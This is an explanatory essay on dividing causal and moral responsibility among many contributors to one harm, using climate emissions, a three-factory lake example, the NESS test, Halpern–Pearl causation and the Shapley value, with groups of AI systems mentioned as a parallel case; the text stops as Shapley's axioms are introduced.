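# Attributing responsibility when many agents cause one outcome: climate change and groups of AI systems

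## What it means to hold one of many contributors responsible

Attributing responsibility means connecting an outcome to the people or organisations that answer for it. This is easy when one person breaks a window, but hard when many parties, acting separately, produce a single harm together, as states, companies and households do when they warm the climate. Attributing such a harm requires working out which parties caused it, how much each contributed, and whether any of them deserves blame, owes compensation or has a duty to act. Philosophers, economists, climate scientists and courts have developed methods for parts of this work, and have debated them in most detail in the case of climate change. Groups of interacting AI systems now raise similar questions, because they can also produce harms that no single system produced alone.

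### Four meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, retold in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, to show how loosely people use the word "responsible". As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. The word refers first to his role, then to his causing the loss, and finally to his soundness of mind. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from Hart's list of the word's senses and distinguishes causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

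Four ideas matter when many agents contribute to a harm. *Causal contribution* is what an agent's act added to the outcome, whether or not the agent was at fault. *Blame* is a moral judgement against the agent for that outcome. *Legal liability* means the agent can be legally sanctioned or made to pay for the damage. Blame and liability are forms of *backward-looking responsibility*, which is responsibility for something that has already happened. *Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to prevent or repair a harm.

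*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a police siege in London that shows how causal contribution, legal liability, criticism and forward-looking duty can fall on different people. Three marksmen shot dead a barrister who was drunk, suicidal and aiming a gun at the officers around his house. The post-mortem found three wounds, each enough to kill, so the causal contribution was the marksmen's. They were not legally liable, because the inquest found that they had fired lawfully, in defence of themselves or others. The jury criticised the handling of the siege. It found that the police should have considered letting the man's wife or a close friend speak to him, that they gave too little weight to his alcoholism, and that their command structure was inadequate. However, the jury also decided that none of these failings had contributed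 to the death. Both the marksmen and their commanders had a forward-looking duty from the start to protect bystanders, relatives and officers.

Nobody was liable in that case, but a person can also be liable for what someone else did. Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, gives the example of a person married to a spendthrift, who may legally owe the spouse's debts without having caused them or deserving reproach.

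Most writers still think that an agent must have helped to cause an outcome before anyone can fairly blame the agent or make it pay. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. The spouse's debts are already a difficulty for that view, and Jamieson notes that the philosopher Carolina Sartorio has argued against it directly. Jamieson also gives a weaker example, in which Kelly does not clear the snow from her pavement and Sean slips. He suggests that we may call Kelly morally but not causally responsible, but this will persuade only a reader who denies that an omission can be a cause.

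Causal contribution may not be as neutral as its definition suggests. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, held that a claim of causal responsibility is the conclusion of a moral argument, not its premise. Jamieson thinks Goodin overstates the point but sees some truth in it, since campaigners often fight over causation before they fight over blame. Abolitionists in the 1790s worked to convince British shoppers that buying sugar implicated them in slavery. The distinction between causation and blame is still worth keeping, because a dispute about how many tonnes a company emitted calls for different evidence from a dispute about whether the company should have stopped.

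Forward-looking responsibility depends least on the past. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) define it as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. Following Goodin, they take this to involve supervision, though others may do the work. The agent confirms that a process is under way that will bring about the result, checks on it from time to time, and changes it if it stops working. Jamieson proposes a version for climate change called intervention-responsibility. An agent has intervention-responsibility for an undesirable state of affairs if it could significantly mitigate it without excessive cost. This definition does not depend on who caused the problem, so a rich country with a short history of emissions could have a great deal of intervention-responsibility.

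Politicians, too, sometimes distinguish backward-looking responsibility for a problem from forward-looking responsibility to address it. In a speech at the 2015 Paris climate conference, quoted in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, Barack Obama acknowledged the role of the United States in creating the problem and separately embraced a responsibility to do something about it. A government could accept either half of that statement and reject the other. But blame normally requires some wrongdoing, and *The Food Warden*, an article on responsibility in synthetic biology, points out that the wrongdoing may be a failure to meet a forward-looking responsibility. An agent that neglects a duty today can therefore be blamed for that neglect later, whatever its share in the original harm.

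### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson was among the first to describe what he called the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials shape a government policy, in so many different ways, that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual responses were to assign responsibility by rank in the hierarchy or to the collective, but he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He instead defended personal responsibility, which depends on whether the individual was a cause of the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

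Officials often excuse their actions by saying "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large organisation this is frequently true, because one employee can replace another. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that the excuse only shifts responsibility onto the possible substitutes, each of whom could make the same excuse. If it is valid for one of them, it is valid for all, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to name an individual who caused the environmental harm of the Gulf oil spill, but easier to name those who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well.

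Thompson concedes that even after an investigator has traced every individual fault, the harm can still look far larger than the faults put together. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) uses climate change as its example and defines the problem as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility. Their later book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, is more exact, judging by the definition given in its Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review. There, the problem arises when the collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for the outcome but none of its individual members can. The book also has a category for people who share no aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid a harm. The world's emitters arguably belong in this category, and their lack of formal organisation makes their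 case harder than the ones Thompson had in mind.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen living by a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will overfish, so he concludes that his own restraint would save nothing and overfishes too. All of them reason this way, and the fish die out. If blame depends on how far an agent believed he could change the probability of the outcome, each fisherman's blame is close to zero. Nobody can call his belief foolish, because it turned out to be correct. Yet the group as a whole is clearly to blame.

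Friedenberg and Halpern base the group's blame on what the fishermen could have done together and how difficult it would have been. If no two of them spoke the same language, coordination was practically impossible and even the group deserves little blame. If they could easily have agreed on a limit, or lobbied for a law imposing one, the group deserves a good deal of blame. By that reasoning, states, which have negotiated over the climate for decades, are easier to blame as a group than the world's motorists, who have no comparable way to negotiate.

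Thompson's own remedy is forward-looking. He would appoint particular people, with enough independence and knowledge, to watch over an organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they neglect the task. He admits the irony that this involves even more people. The remedy also requires a body with the power to appoint the overseers, and no such body exists for the atmosphere. Jamieson observes that the international climate regime cannot bind countries that do not want to be bound.

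### Counterfactuals and baselines

To find an agent's causal contribution, people usually compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent's act. A claim about what would have happened if something had been different is called a *counterfactual*. In the London siege, if one marksman had been distracted and had not fired, the barrister would still have died, because the other two would have shot him. If the police had let his wife speak to him, he might have surrendered. The jury thought this would have made no difference, his family and friends disagreed, and nobody could test who was right. Tests of causation rely on counterfactuals, so they share this uncertainty.

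A counterfactual also needs a *baseline*, an alternative to compare with what the agent actually did. Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian at 70 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50. She would not have hit him if she had stayed at home, but she might still have hit him, perhaps less hard, if she had kept to the limit. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they give different accounts of what her driving added. For a country's emissions, the baseline might be emitting nothing, emitting what a treaty allows, or emitting an equal share per inhabitant. The country's contribution depends on the baseline, even though its measured emissions do not, and physics cannot determine which baseline is right.

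### Why climate contributions are hard to pick out

Attribution in the climate case depends on how greenhouse gases behave. They mix and disperse rapidly wherever they come from, as *Ethics, climate change and health* notes, so a tonne of carbon dioxide from Lagos warms the planet as much as a tonne from Oslo. Carbon dioxide also accumulates in the atmosphere. Jamieson cites a calculation that if all carbon dioxide emissions stopped once the concentration reached 450 parts per million, the concentration and the surface temperature would still be above their pre-industrial levels in the year 3000, and the sea would still be rising.

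Because carbon dioxide's warming effect lasts so long, warming is roughly proportional to everything humanity has emitted so far, not to any single year's emissions. Scientists can therefore express a temperature goal as a carbon budget. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, quote an estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, of 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees. Emissions since that estimate have used up much of this budget.

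The damage does not rise in proportion to emissions. Heitzig and Hiller give the example of the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. Ice reflects more sunlight than water does, so as it melts, the surroundings absorb more heat and more ice melts. Past a temperature that scientists know only imprecisely, this process becomes irreversible, and the sea may rise by several metres over the following centuries. For this reason, Heitzig and Hiller object to the common practice of equating an emitter's responsibility with its cumulative emissions. They grant that the measure is easy to calculate and explain. But it counts every tonne equally, and a tonne that helps to push an ice sheet past its threshold may do far more harm than one that does not.

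Five features of such harms make it hard to identify anyone's contribution. The most obvious is *accumulation*, in which many small inputs enter one stock and no one can tell them apart afterwards. Jamieson gives the example of carbon from a single car. Within five years, most of its molecules will probably dissolve in the ocean or enter plants and soil, while other molecules leave the ocean and replace them in the air. So although we can measure how much carbon the car added to the stock, we cannot trace its molecules to a flood.

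*Interaction* means that the effect of one contribution depends on another. TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, a teaching case for engineers, describes a new material that becomes carcinogenic on contact with washing powder. A cleaner develops cancer and dies. Four people's actions led to the death, but none of them alone seems responsible. There is no obvious way to divide the cause of the cancer between the material and the powder. The climate also has interactions, since one collapsing ice sheet adds to the warming that threatens the next.

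In *overdetermination*, there are more contributions than the outcome needed, so removing any one of them may not change the outcome. Examples include the three fatal wounds in the siege and the 100 fishermen, when 10 would have been enough.

*Delay* separates the act from the harm, often by generations in the climate case, so some contributors are dead and some victims are not yet born. It also makes it harder to say how a victim would have fared without the emissions. Jamieson takes up the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that large economic changes alter who meets whom and therefore which children are born. Someone born in 2150 cannot easily complain that emissions deprived her of a better climate, because without those emissions she would probably not have existed.

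The last feature is *harm that passes through other people's choices*. A warmer atmosphere changes the odds of a heatwave or a hailstorm, but the number of people who die in a heatwave depends partly on how they built their houses and whether anyone warned them. Jamieson's examples of possible end results range from an insurance claim for a dented BMW to the collapse of a government. The further along the causal chain a loss occurs, the more people's decisions also helped produce it.

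### Three factories and a lake

We can compare methods of attribution using a simple example. Factory A discharges 60 units of waste into a lake, and factories B and C discharge 30 each, for a total of 120. The fish die once the total reaches 80. The baseline is a discharge of zero unless stated otherwise. If A had a permit for 50 units and we used that as its baseline instead, its discharge would exceed the baseline by only 10.

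Van de Poel and Sand discuss a similar case by Gunnar Björnsson, in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour the same amount of a substance into a lake, and any two of the amounts are enough to poison it. Van de Poel and Sand report an inclination to call all three equally responsible. That judgment is easy when the amounts are equal, but the factories discharge different amounts, so it is not clear that they should share the responsibility equally, or even that they are all causes in the same sense.

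The lake example is much simpler than the climate, because it includes accumulation and overdetermination but leaves out the other complications. The waste from one factory does not react with the waste from another, the fish die at once, nobody else's decision comes between the discharge and the deaths, and the threshold is sharp and known in advance. Jamieson warns against taking such pictures literally, including the popular comparison of the atmosphere to a bathtub that fills and then overflows. Carbon from a car instead slightly disturbs a cycle with many flows and feedbacks, some of which have their own thresholds. A method that works for the lake may therefore still fail for the climate, but a method that gives absurd results even for three factories and one threshold is unlikely to work for two hundred countries.

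The discharges, the threshold and the result are all certain, so people can disagree only about which of the three factories caused the fish to die and how much of the loss each should be held responsible for.

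## Testing whether one agent was a cause

### The but-for test

Lawyers and philosophers usually begin with the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, factory A was a cause of the deaths, because without its 60 units the lake would have received only the 60 from B and C, and the fish would have lived. Neither B nor C was a cause, because removing either one's 30 units would still have left 90, and 80 is enough to kill the fish.

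It is hard to accept that B and C were not causes, because each fails the test only because the other also released waste. If C had shut down for the year, B's waste would have raised the total from 60 to 90, and B would have been a cause. The result is worse when the discharges are equal. If each factory had released 40 units, the total would still have been 120, and removing any one factory would have left 80, which is just enough to kill the fish. All three would then fail the test, and by this test nobody would have caused the fish to die, although only the factories' waste killed them.

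Some writers accept this kind of result. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) report that the legal theorist Friedrich Toepel denies that any one of several surplus contributors was a cause. The philosopher John Mackie held that the contributors together were a cause, though none was individually. Wright and Puppe call this illogical, which seems too harsh, since a group can do things that none of its members does. But Mackie's view brings back the problem of many hands, because it implies that the factories together killed the fish even though no single factory did.

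### The NESS test

Hart and his co-author Tony Honoré described a less demanding test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright worked out in detail, beginning with *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). The test is called *NESS*, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. Fumerton and Kress wrote in *Causation and the Law* (2001) that most scholars thought Wright's version improved on Hart and Honoré's.

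B passes this test because A and B together discharged 90 units, which was enough to kill the fish, and A's 60 alone would not have been. C passes for the same reason, and A passes because it is a necessary element of both sets. For the but-for test, we subtract B's waste from everything that was in the lake, whereas for NESS we may first set C's waste aside and then check whether A's would have been enough without B's. If each factory had discharged 40 units, any two would have formed a sufficient set and neither would have been enough alone, so all three would be causes.

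Whether an agent counts as a cause can depend on how finely we divide the contributions. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a case of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to do the damage. If we treat each discharge as a single block, the larger one is sufficient alone and the smaller one is never necessary. But if we count only 4 of the 15 units, they are not sufficient alone, and adding the other defendant's 13 makes 17, which is sufficient, so the smaller discharge becomes a cause.

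Halpern suggests treating the larger polluter's discharge as a single block if the polluter could only switch it on or off, and dividing it more finely if the polluter could adjust the flow. Countries and companies can adjust their emissions, which favours the finer division. But almost any discharge, however small, would then count as a cause. A polluter that added half a unit to the other defendant's 15 would also be a cause, because we could count only 13.5 of the 15 and find that the last half unit was necessary.

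### Two stones and one bottle

The standard difficulty for NESS is *pre-emption*, in which one potential cause brings about the outcome before another can. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. It seems obvious that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. But Suzy fails the but-for test, because without her throw Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. On a quick reading of NESS, both Suzy and Billy pass, since an accurate throw is sufficient to break the bottle.

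Wright answers that the set containing Billy's throw was incomplete, because a stone can break a bottle only if the bottle is intact when the stone arrives, and this one had already broken. Wright and Puppe make the same point about two fires, one of which reaches a house that the other has already burned down. They distinguish conditions that merely guarantee an outcome from conditions that complete a causal process leading to it. For example, drinking a lethal poison with no antidote guarantees death within hours, but if an attacker beheads the drinker first, the process of death by poisoning never finishes.

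Halpern doubts that the test, as worded, contains this distinction. In his example, also adapted from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Wright would add to the set containing the poison the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoned tea was sufficient for her death without that condition, because either she would live long enough for the poison to kill her or she would already be dead. He also asks where the list of conditions should stop, and whether it should include that Pamela had no natural immunity or that nobody gave her an antidote.

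Halpern is right about the wording, and Wright's distinction picks out the right culprit. But to apply it, an investigator must already know whether the poison or the bullet caused the death, which is most of what we wanted the test to establish. A post-mortem could settle that in Pamela's case. In other cases we need a more explicit way to describe how each act leads to the outcome.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

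A *structural causal model* provides such a description, using variables and equations that determine the values of some variables from others. The model of the lake has four variables. *A*, *B* and *C* are the factories' discharges, and *F* is 1 if the fish die and 0 if they live. The equation sets *F* to 1 if *A* + *B* + *C* is at least 80, and to 0 otherwise. Background facts outside the model, such as the orders that kept each factory running, set *A*, *B* and *C* to their actual values of 60, 30 and 30.

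To ask a counterfactual question, we replace a variable's usual equation with a value we choose and work out what follows. The equations work in one direction only, so setting *B* to 0 can change whether the fish die, but imagining that somebody rescues the fish doesn't change the discharges.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define causation in *Causes and Explanations*. The definition has three versions, and the latest is the easiest to state. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, counts an act, or a combination of acts, as a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

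- **AC1.** The act and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is some alternative to the act, and some set of other variables (possibly empty), such that if we switch to the alternative and hold those other variables at the values they actually had, the outcome does not happen.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of the combination meets the first two conditions.

AC1 is obvious, and AC3 removes irrelevant extras. Without AC3, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the main condition. If the set of other variables is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so anything that passes the but-for test also passes AC2.

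In the lake, A's discharge is therefore a cause. B's discharge alone is not, because the fish still die if we set *B* to 0, whether or not we hold A's and C's discharges at their actual levels. But if we set both *B* and *C* to 0, the total falls to 60 and the fish live. Setting only one of them to 0 would not save the fish, so B's and C's discharges together are a cause, and Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*. He notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his definition.

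The model of the bottle example needs variables for whether each child throws, whether each stone hits the intact bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's stone hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either stone hits. Billy's stone did not hit, so AC2 allows us to hold that fact fixed. If we then remove Suzy's throw, nothing hits the bottle and it doesn't shatter, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's stone still shatters the bottle, whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause. It is not part of a cause either, because AC3 rules out any combination that adds something unnecessary to Suzy's throw.

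A rule in German law counts each of several conditions as a cause if removing any one of them would leave the outcome unchanged but removing all of them would not. The rule gives a sensible result for B and C. But Wright and Puppe object that it doesn't distinguish Suzy's position from Billy's, and that it counts irrelevant facts as causes if we add them to the group. Halpern's definition also involves removing several conditions at once, but it avoids both problems because AC2 distinguishes Suzy from Billy and AC3 excludes the irrelevant facts.

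The answer still depends on the model. If we leave out the variables for which stone hit the bottle, the two throws have identical roles and Billy's throw becomes part of a cause. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage, because people who disagree can argue openly about which model describes the situation better. A sceptic could object that the modeller chose the variables to get the desired result. That objection would be fair for a variable defined as "shattered by Suzy's stone", which Halpern says borders on cheating. It is weaker for a variable that records whether Billy's stone hit an intact bottle, since a camera could have captured that.

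The two earlier versions also let us hold other variables fixed at values that they never had. If we imagine that C discharges nothing, the fish's survival depends on B, so we can call B a cause outright. As a safeguard, the fish must still die in the imagined situation if B discharges its usual 30 units, and they do. This safeguard was too weak in the original version. Suppose one man loads a friend's gun, the friend never fires, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. By imagining that the friend had fired and the third man had not, we could count loading the unused gun as a cause of the death. Halpern and Pearl tightened the safeguard to exclude this, and the latest version excludes it more simply by allowing only actual values.

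That restriction can mean that a polluter no longer counts as a cause. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the latest version of the definition, only the larger company is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the smaller company is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Halpern is unsure which answer is right, though he observes that the law would typically count both companies as causes. Similarly, if A discharged 80 units into the lake instead of 60, B and C would no longer be even part of a cause, although their own conduct would not have changed.

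In cases like the original lake, the latest version and NESS agree about who contributed. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a method for auditing groups of autonomous software agents, proves that they agree whenever a further contribution can never prevent the outcome. In the lake, for example, the smallest sufficient sets are A with B, and A with C. To save the fish, we have to break up both sets by removing either A or both B and C. Those are the two causes we found under Halpern's definition, and together they include all three factories, as the sufficient sets do. The proof does not cover the bottle, because Suzy's throw stops Billy's stone from hitting.

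NESS can also handle the bottle case if we apply it within a model. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) formalises the test as a chain in which each event is a necessary element of a sufficient set for the next. Suzy's throw leads to her stone hitting the bottle, and that leads to the bottle shattering. Billy's chain is incomplete because his stone never hit an intact bottle. So Wright and Halpern disagree more about how much of the causal process the test itself should spell out than about who caused what.

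### Degrees of responsibility

The test so far only tells us whether B and C were causes, but most people would also say that they mattered less than A. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a *degree of responsibility* equal to 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that we would have to change to make the agent *critical*, meaning that the outcome depends on that agent alone. An agent that was not a cause has degree 0. Despite its name, the degree of responsibility measures causal contribution, since Chockler and Halpern use a separate degree of blame to account for what the agent knew.

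A is already critical, so *k* is 0 and its degree is 1. Only one change, C discharging nothing, is needed to make B critical, so B's degree is 1/2, and C's is the same. Now suppose that 100 drivers each add one unit of pollution and that 50 units are enough to cause a harm. A driver is critical only when the total is exactly 50, so 50 of the others would have to stay at home first, and each driver's degree is 1/51.

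The degrees need not add up to 1:

| Case | Degree of each contributor | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Three factories | A 1, B 1/2, C 1/2 | 2 |
| 100 drivers, 50 units enough | 1/51 each | about 1.96 |
| Election won 11–0 | 1/6 for each voter | about 1.83 |
| Election won 6–5 | 1 for each winning voter | 6 |
| Two stones | Suzy 1/2, Billy 0 | 1/2 |

Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if we make her critical by imagining that Billy does not throw. It is 1 if we instead imagine that Billy throws accurately but somehow misses, which the definition strictly permits. Chockler and Halpern discuss both options and suggest that the second may be unreasonable.

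The sums vary because we calculate each factory's degree in a different situation. A's degree comes from the situation as it was, and B's from one in which C has stopped discharging. The degrees measure how close each factory was to being decisive, and several agents can be fully decisive at once. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result, so it would be odd to give each a degree of only one sixth. But a court dividing a bill for the dead fish could not charge A the whole amount and B and C half each. It would need a method that divides a fixed total, such as the Shapley value.

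The measure also takes little account of the size of each agent's contribution. If A discharged 75 units instead of 60, the degrees of responsibility in the lake example would be the same. In a starker example from Halpern, one person controls 1,000 votes and may split them between the candidates, while another controls a single vote. If both support the winner, the person with one vote still has a degree of 1/2, because only one other person would have to vote differently to make that vote critical.

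Halpern calls the definition naive and considers several alternatives. One is to give larger contributors more weight. Another is to count how many of the possible changes would make an agent critical. If one supporter of the winner controls 8 votes and the other 3, only three of the eight ways the first could vote differently make the second critical, so the second would get 3/8. A third is to use 1/2ᵏ, which shrinks much faster as k grows. Each of the 100 drivers would then have a degree of about one in a quadrillion instead of 1/51. Halpern cites some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly as the original formula implies, and later work suggesting that they also consider how many ways an agent could become critical. Neither finding justifies much confidence in the exact fractions. The formula's ranking of the factories is more believable than the claim that A was exactly twice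 as responsible as B.

### What exactly happened?

All these results concern the outcome "the fish died". Suppose we instead describe the outcome as "the lake received 120 units of waste". Without B, it would have received 90. Every factory now passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1, although none of them acted differently.

Halpern (2015) describes a similar case in which lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down. If the model includes only whether the forest burned, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. If it also includes how intense the fire was, because the two together might produce a fiercer blaze, each is a cause by itself. Halpern thinks the result should change in this way, because we presumably care about the intensity if we include it.

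Wright and Puppe are suspicious of rescuing the but-for test by describing the injury in more detail, because this would make anything a cause. If two fires merge and destroy a house, a lawyer can make each fire seem necessary by describing the injury as the destruction of the house with this particular pattern of debris. But if the description of an injury includes the hat the victim was wearing, whoever sold him the hat also contributed to the injury. Specifying the time of death does not solve the problem either. Wright and Puppe mention a traveller in the desert whose enemy poisons his water. Another enemy, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. The second enemy killed him but may not have shortened his life.

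These objections are convincing against details that a lawyer adds only to obtain a verdict, but weaker against details that affect how bad the harm is, such as the temperature of a heatwave. Suppose that a heatwave reaches 40 degrees, that it would have reached 38 without any human emissions, and that 20 countries each added a tenth of a degree. If the outcome is "the temperature rose above 35", neither any single country nor humanity as a whole was a cause. If it is "the temperature rose above 39", humanity was a cause. No single country passes the but-for test, but each passes NESS and has a degree of responsibility of 1/10, because nine other countries would have to stop emitting before that country became critical. If the outcome is "the temperature reached 40", every country passes the but-for test and has a degree of 1.

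The campaign group Plan B divides the but-for test for a climate claimant into two questions. The first is whether the damage would have occurred without man-made climate change, and the second is whether the relevant degree of climate change would have occurred without the defendant. In the example, the 39-degree description favours the claimant on the first question and the defendant on the second.

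The best way to choose a description of the outcome is to look at the loss. A farmer whose crop dies above 39 degrees loses nothing more when the temperature reaches 40, so for her the relevant outcome is that it passed 39. For a hospital that admits more patients with every tenth of a degree, the exact temperature matters, and so does the tenth of a degree that each country contributed.

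## Dividing a joint outcome into shares

Once we have decided which outcome matters, we can ask how much of it to assign to each contributor. Economists study this problem in *cooperative game theory*, which deals with dividing a benefit or cost that several parties have produced together. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply it to harms. In one of their examples, which has the same structure as the lake, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a salmon pond, where 75 units are lethal. The method applies even though the firms had no common plan, because it requires only that their acts had a single result.

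For each possible group *S* of contributors, Ferey and Dehez define *v*(*S*) as the harm that would have occurred if the members of *S* had acted as they did and everyone else had kept to the baseline. We can observe only *v*(*N*), the actual harm, where *N* is the full set of contributors. The other values are counterfactual. If we count the loss of the fish as 1, *v* is 1 for A with B, for A with C and for all three factories. It is 0 for every other group, including B with C.

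### Four rules

Each of these rules assigns part of the harm to an agent *i*:

- **Proportional to input:** *v*(*N*) × *x*ᵢ / *X*, where *x*ᵢ is the agent's own input and *X* is everyone's input added together.
- **All-but-one:** *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*). We remove the agent and leave everyone else in place.
- **Add-one-to-none:** *v*(*i* alone) − *v*(nobody). We add the agent to a world without the others.
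- **Shapley value:** the average of *v*(*P* with *i*) − *v*(*P*) over every order in which the agents could arrive, where *P* is the group that arrived before *i*.

For the lake, the rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to input | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| All-but-one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add-one-to-none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

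The proportional rule needs the least information, since we only have to measure the discharges. For greenhouse gases, even this is complicated. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, point out that two companies with equal cumulative emissions may have added different amounts to today's concentration, because land and sea have absorbed more of the older company's carbon. On the other hand, the older carbon had already warmed the Earth and used up some of the capacity of land and sea to absorb more. To add methane to carbon dioxide, we also need a conversion rate between them.

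All-but-one expresses the but-for test as a number. Its shares add up to 1 in the lake example only by coincidence. If each factory had discharged 40 units, every share would be 0. If there had been only two factories, each discharging 40 units, both would have been necessary and each would get the whole loss. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that this formula misleads us whenever several agents are involved, partly because it double-counts in this way.

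Add-one-to-none tests whether an agent alone would have been sufficient for the harm, and none of the factories was. The NESS test, which Ferey and Dehez express in the same notation, covers groups of every size, as does the Shapley value. So if no contribution can prevent the harm, an agent's Shapley share is above zero exactly when the agent passes the NESS test.

Three factories can arrive in six orders:

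| Order | Running total | Factory whose arrival kills the fish |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60, 90, 120 | B |
| A, C, B | 60, 90, 120 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 90, 120 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 60, 120 | A |
| C, A, B | 30, 90, 120 | A |
| C, B, A | 30, 60, 120 | A |

A makes the difference in four of the six possible orders, and B and C in one each. Averaging over all the orders keeps the shares from depending on when the factories actually discharged. If we used the real dates and the factories had discharged in the order A, B, C, then B would bear the entire loss and C none of it, although B and C released the same amount.

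We can also calculate the Shapley value from groups instead of orders. For each group *S* that doesn't include agent *i*, we multiply *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) by |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!, where |*S*| is the size of the group and *n* is the number of agents, and then add up the results. The multiplier is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group comes before the agent. Nobody comes before A in 1/3 of the orders, only B in 1/6, only C in 1/6, and both in 1/3. A adds 0 when nobody comes before it and 1 otherwise, so its share is again 2/3.

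### When harm grows faster than emissions

Suppose harm equals the square of total emissions, and two emitters release 2 units and 1 unit. The total harm is 3² = 9. It would have been 1 without the larger emitter and 4 without the smaller.

| Rule | Emitter of 2 | Emitter of 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-but-one | 9 − 1 = 8 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 13 |
| Add-one-to-none | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 3 | 9 |
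| Shapley value | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The larger emitter would have done 4 units of harm alone and the smaller would have done 1. The remaining 4 units occur only because both emitted. All-but-one assigns this joint harm to each emitter in full, so the sum is 4 too high, while add-one-to-none assigns it to neither, so the sum is 4 too low. The average of the two methods assigns each emitter half of the joint harm. This average equals the Shapley value here because two agents can arrive in only two orders, and each agent adds its add-one-to-none amount when it comes first and its all-but-one amount when it comes last.

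The average also works for more agents if the harm consists only of what each would cause alone and what each pair adds by acting together. If harm is the square of total emissions, emitters of 2, 1 and 1 units cause a harm of 16. All-but-one gives 12, 7 and 7, and add-one-to-none gives 4, 1 and 1. The averages are 8, 4 and 4, which are the Shapley values and add up to 16. Quilcaille and colleagues use the same average to estimate how much each fossil fuel or cement producer contributed to the probability of a heatwave.

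In the lake, however, the average gives A 1/2 and B and C nothing, which leaves half of the loss unassigned. A and B together would have killed the fish, and so would A and C, but the fish can die only once. We must therefore count one loss for each of those pairs and subtract one for the trio. The Shapley value assigns a third of that subtraction to each factory, whereas the average assigns half to each and so subtracts too much. The same problem appears in the table of orders, where B makes a difference only when it arrives second, immediately after A, but the average uses only first and last place.

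The proportional rule would also give shares of 6 and 3, since the larger emitter released two thirds of the total. The two rules agree for any number of emitters when harm is the square of total emissions. So Heitzig and Hiller's objection to counting cumulative emissions, that damage does not rise in proportion to them, is not enough to refute proportional shares. If harm were the cube of emissions, the total would be 27, which the proportional rule would divide into 18 and 9 and the Shapley value into 17 and 10. The rules can differ much more when there is a sharp threshold. If A discharges 80 units, enough to cause the loss alone, the Shapley value assigns the whole loss to A, but the proportional rule still assigns three sevenths of it to B and C.

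### The four axioms

The Shapley value is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, derived it from four requirements, or *axioms*, that only this rule satisfies:

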